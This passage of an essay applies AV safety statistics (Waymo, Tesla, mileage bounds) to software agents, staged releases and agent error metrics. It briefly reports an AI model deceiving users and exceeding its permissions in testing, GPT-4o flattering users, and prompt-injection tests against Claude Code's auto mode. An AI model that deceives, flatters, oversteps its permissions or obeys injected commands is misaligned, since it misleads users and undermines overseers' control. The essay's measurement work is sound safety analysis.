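California requires 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles. If a company drives them without an injury crash, the true rate could still be as high as

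3 ÷ 50,000 = 60 per million miles

That is 16 times Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 and 40 times the IIHS figure of 1.49. The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without an event to show with confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Event | Human rate | Trouble-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash, Waymo's benchmark | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
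| Injury crash, IIHS | 1.49 per million miles | 2 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death, Waymo's benchmark | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death, US average | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

The calculation in the last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They pointed out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

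When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a driver ready to take over, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Even with no injury crashes, 74,000 miles would rule out only rates above about 40 injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo had to rely on other evidence, including simulation and supervised driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor crashes, which are much more common than severe ones. Waymo later reported no injuries in its first million driverless miles.

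Simulation can reduce the mileage needed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose an outside test that makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for this. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and the car crashes in 10 of 5,000 simulated cases. Its crash rate from this cause would be

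(10 ÷ 5,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.2 per million miles

The answer is only as good as the simulated traffic and the estimate of how often such cut-ins happen.

### Deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but they included fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco as the first fatal one involving a driverless car with nobody inside. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider later died in hospital. Another death came after the period Waymo's figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

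When a record includes some events, the 3 in the formula gets larger. It becomes about 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. With two fatal crashes by June 2026, the upper limit for Waymo is

6.3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on roads other than freeways. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to rule out a similar rate. It acknowledges this and doesn't report deaths as a separate category.

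In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman says Waymo will need to drive about a billion miles before anyone knows how its fatality rate compares with that of human drivers. According to the article, Waymo has withdrawn a claim that its technology is already reducing deaths. Koopman is right that the question is open. But Waymo's cars have had 3 crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58, so they likely cause fewer deaths on city streets too.

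### Tesla's much smaller record

Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. Until late January, the robotaxis carried passengers only with an employee aboard, so the record mostly covers supervised driving. Tesla removes almost all the important details from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened.

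Even taken at face value, Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 380,000 unsupervised miles is consistent with a rate of up to 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the benchmark Waymo uses for human drivers. A fleet that drove as well as the average person would have about a 24% chance of matching that record.

By December 2026 Tesla had announced 10 million autonomous miles. Over that distance, average drivers in Waymo's cities would have had roughly 38 injury crashes, and Waymo about 7. Tesla may therefore already have driven enough for a useful comparison on injuries. Outsiders would need its mileage by city and month, separate totals for driving with and without a monitor, and unredacted crash reports. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that there is no common standard for judging safety claims because companies report in different ways.

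IIHS wants the federal government to require companies to report mileage. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

### The same calculation for an agent

Suppose a firm wants to be 95% confident that its agent causes a serious loss in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. If it sees no serious losses, it needs

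3 ÷ (1 ÷ 100,000) = 300,000 tasks

After one serious loss, it would need about 470,000 tasks. A workshop that processes 100 invoices a month would take 250 years to reach 300,000. The IT supplier, with 10,000 a month, would take two and a half years, and a developer whose agents do a million tasks a day would take about seven hours.

A large developer can therefore collect the tasks easily, but it also has to know how each one ended. A crash is usually obvious, but a leaked file may go unnoticed. If people notice only half of all serious losses, the developer needs 600,000 tasks without a reported loss. Checking every result of 300,000 tasks instead, at three minutes each, would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's work.

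The same formula applies to test results. A developer that reports a failure rate of 0% should give the number of trials, because the true rate could be as high as 3% after 100 trials but only 0.03% after 10,000. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against each model in Claude Code's auto mode and none succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, even for attacks of the same kind.

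The calculation assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. If only 1% of the 300,000 tasks were payments, the firm would have seen 3,000 payments without a serious loss, so the true rate of serious losses on payments could be as high as one in 1,000. If the firm then used the agent only for payments, its risk per task could be 100 times the limit it had set.

Tasks may also share a cause of failure. If 100 firms each run 3,000 tasks, and the danger comes from how a firm has set up its agent, the developer has tested only 100 set-ups and can be confident only that fewer than about 3% are dangerous. Similarly, an old model's record counts for a new one only if they behave alike. Waymo combines results from many software versions, but each version does the same job.

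Attackers make the calculation much less reliable, because an agent that has completed 300,000 tasks safely can fail repeatedly the day after someone publishes an effective attack. Liu and colleagues' method doesn't solve this, because it needs a stable estimate of how often each danger occurs.

### Did releasing in stages help?

No published controlled study compares staged with immediate release of either robotaxis or software agents. The only evidence comes from individual cases, which support different conclusions.

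| Fault | Stage before wider release | When the fault appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded its permissions | Internal testing | Before release |
| A Waymo car got into trouble on a flooded road in San Antonio | Rides by invitation | During that stage |
| GPT-4o flattered users | Trial with a small share of users | After full release |
| Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes | Specialists aboard, then employee rides | After public freeway trips began |
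| Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up in a blackout | Years of service with smaller fleets | After the fleet had grown |
| CrowdStrike's file crashed computers | None | At once, on about 8.5 million machines |

Waymo suspended its San Antonio service for a time, The New Republic reports, and did not open it to everyone until October. Limiting the service to invited riders reduced the number of people affected there, but Waymo was already carrying the public in other cities that can flood.

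A small release stage is best at catching faults that are common and easy to recognise, such as CrowdStrike's. It is less useful when a fault appears only in rare conditions or in a large fleet, and it can miss even a common fault if nobody measures the right thing, as with GPT-4o. Waymo's careful approach to freeways did not remove a danger that led the state to act, as KTVU reported in November 2026 in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, notes that some of the company's faults have continued after a software fix.

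Counting such cases can't show how often staged release works, because the public hears about faults that get past the early stages, but companies have little reason to announce the ones they catch early.

The limits can also cause harm. The car that stopped on Route 101 did so because Waymo was still introducing freeway driving and hadn't cleared that car for it. In March 2026, a rider in Miami reported that a Waymo had braked hard at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. Supervision has risks too. Understanding AI describes a May Mobility safety driver in Atlanta who fell asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering and caused it to hit a fire hydrant.

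The best evidence for canary releases comes from cloud computing. In 2020, Microsoft engineers described Gandalf, a program that monitors updates to the company's Azure cloud as they spread and stops those that seem to cause faults. For one major group of updates, about 92% of its decisions to stop an update were correct, and no bad update in that group caused a major outage in Azure's computing service. This is good evidence that staged rollouts can catch server faults that engineers know how to measure. But Microsoft did not compare staged rollouts with updates released everywhere at once, and a crashed server is much easier to detect than an agent's bad decision.

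*Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, surveyed 306 people who build or run software agents. Among the agents it examined, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Many firms evidently supervise their agents closely, but the study didn't test whether this reduces harm.

Developers also publish too few safety results for researchers to compare cautious and fast releases. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them.

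Even with better data, a simple comparison between companies would be misleading. A company that releases carefully probably also tests more, hires more safety staff and has more patient investors, and any of these could explain why its product has fewer accidents. Staging alone also doesn't make a good robotaxi company. Cruise and Waymo received their first California deployment permits on the same day and both expanded in steps, but Cruise lost its permits two years later.

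Even if a company learns nothing from a small first stage, that stage limits the harm an unsafe system can do, provided that the company stops before expanding. This can be shown without an experiment. Waymo drove about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. If its cars had been ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about 5 injury crashes at the 2022 mileage and about 900 at the 2024 mileage.

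Going slowly also causes harm when the new system is safer than what it replaces. Each million miles that Waymo's cars drive instead of people prevents about three injury crashes by Waymo's figures, or a little over one by the IIHS figures. Delaying 10 million miles could therefore mean 12 to 31 more injury crashes. A company can't know at the start that its cars are that good, so some delay is reasonable, but it should shorten the stages as the evidence improves.

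Waymo has shortened the stages of its releases. Data from its newer cities could eventually show whether that was safe, but its published comparison with human drivers still covers only five areas, which do not include Dallas, San Antonio or San Diego.

An agent developer could run an experiment by randomly assigning its updates, except urgent security fixes, to a one-day or a seven-day trial with a small share of users, then counting the serious faults that reached everyone. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and the long trial catches 80% of them while the short one catches 40%. With 100 updates in each group, about two faults would escape the long trial and six would escape the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 in each group, the numbers would be about 10 and 30, which would be convincing. A developer that makes five changes a day to its models,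 instructions and tools could finish the larger experiment in 200 days.

### What agents still lack

Researchers can argue about Waymo's human benchmark because they agree on the mile as the basic unit and police have recorded human crashes for decades. Software agents have no agreed unit like the mile and no comparable record of human mistakes.

Counting mistakes per action instead of per job can change which agent looks safer. Suppose one agent takes 50 small actions per job and makes a mistake in one job out of 10, while another takes 5 larger actions per job and makes a mistake in one job out of 20. The second agent makes half as many mistakes per job, but it makes one mistake every 100 actions, compared with one every 500 for the first.

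| | Actions per job | Mistakes per job | Mistakes per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 50 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Second agent | 5 | 5% | 1% |

One agent can look five times as safe as another when failures are counted per action, even though it spoils twice as many jobs. Counting failures per hour is no better, because a faster agent does more work in each hour. Money is a suitable measure for payments but not for a leaked medical file.

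In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR proposed a possible common unit, human working time. It timed skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before an AI model's chance of success fell to half. A developer could use this unit to report serious losses per 1,000 hours of human work replaced. But METR's measure covers only success or failure, so an agent that gives up harmlessly counts the same as one that deletes a database.

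OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models directly with people. Experts in 44 occupations judge work by models and by professionals without being told which is which. The results help an employer decide whether an agent is competent, but they don't measure how often a model or a professional would send money to a fraudster during a year of ordinary work.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* proposes measures for release decisions, including how often an agent breaks its constraints, how completely it records its actions and how often attacks on it succeed. None of the seven earlier surveys in its comparison gave this kind of guidance. These measures would help a developer compare two versions of an agent, but they don't include comparable rates for people doing the same job.

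Anthropic's experiment with planted commands includes a human baseline, but only for supervising a coding agent. An office that wants to replace a clerk with an agent needs to know how often clerks make serious mistakes, and most firms have never counted those mistakes.

This would be fairly cheap to measure for narrow jobs. The IT supplier could take 2,000 old invoices, plant 200 faults such as changed bank details and repeated invoice numbers, and give them all to both the agent and an experienced bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper missed 20 faults and the agent missed 4, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. At two minutes an invoice and $30 an hour, the bookkeeper's time would cost about $2,000. Using several bookkeepers would be better, because one person may be unusually careful or careless.

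People tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested. The supplier could instead mix planted invoices into a bookkeeper's normal work over several months, if she agrees, and block the payments. The resulting human error rate would apply only to invoices, so a general-purpose agent would need a separate rate for each common job it does.
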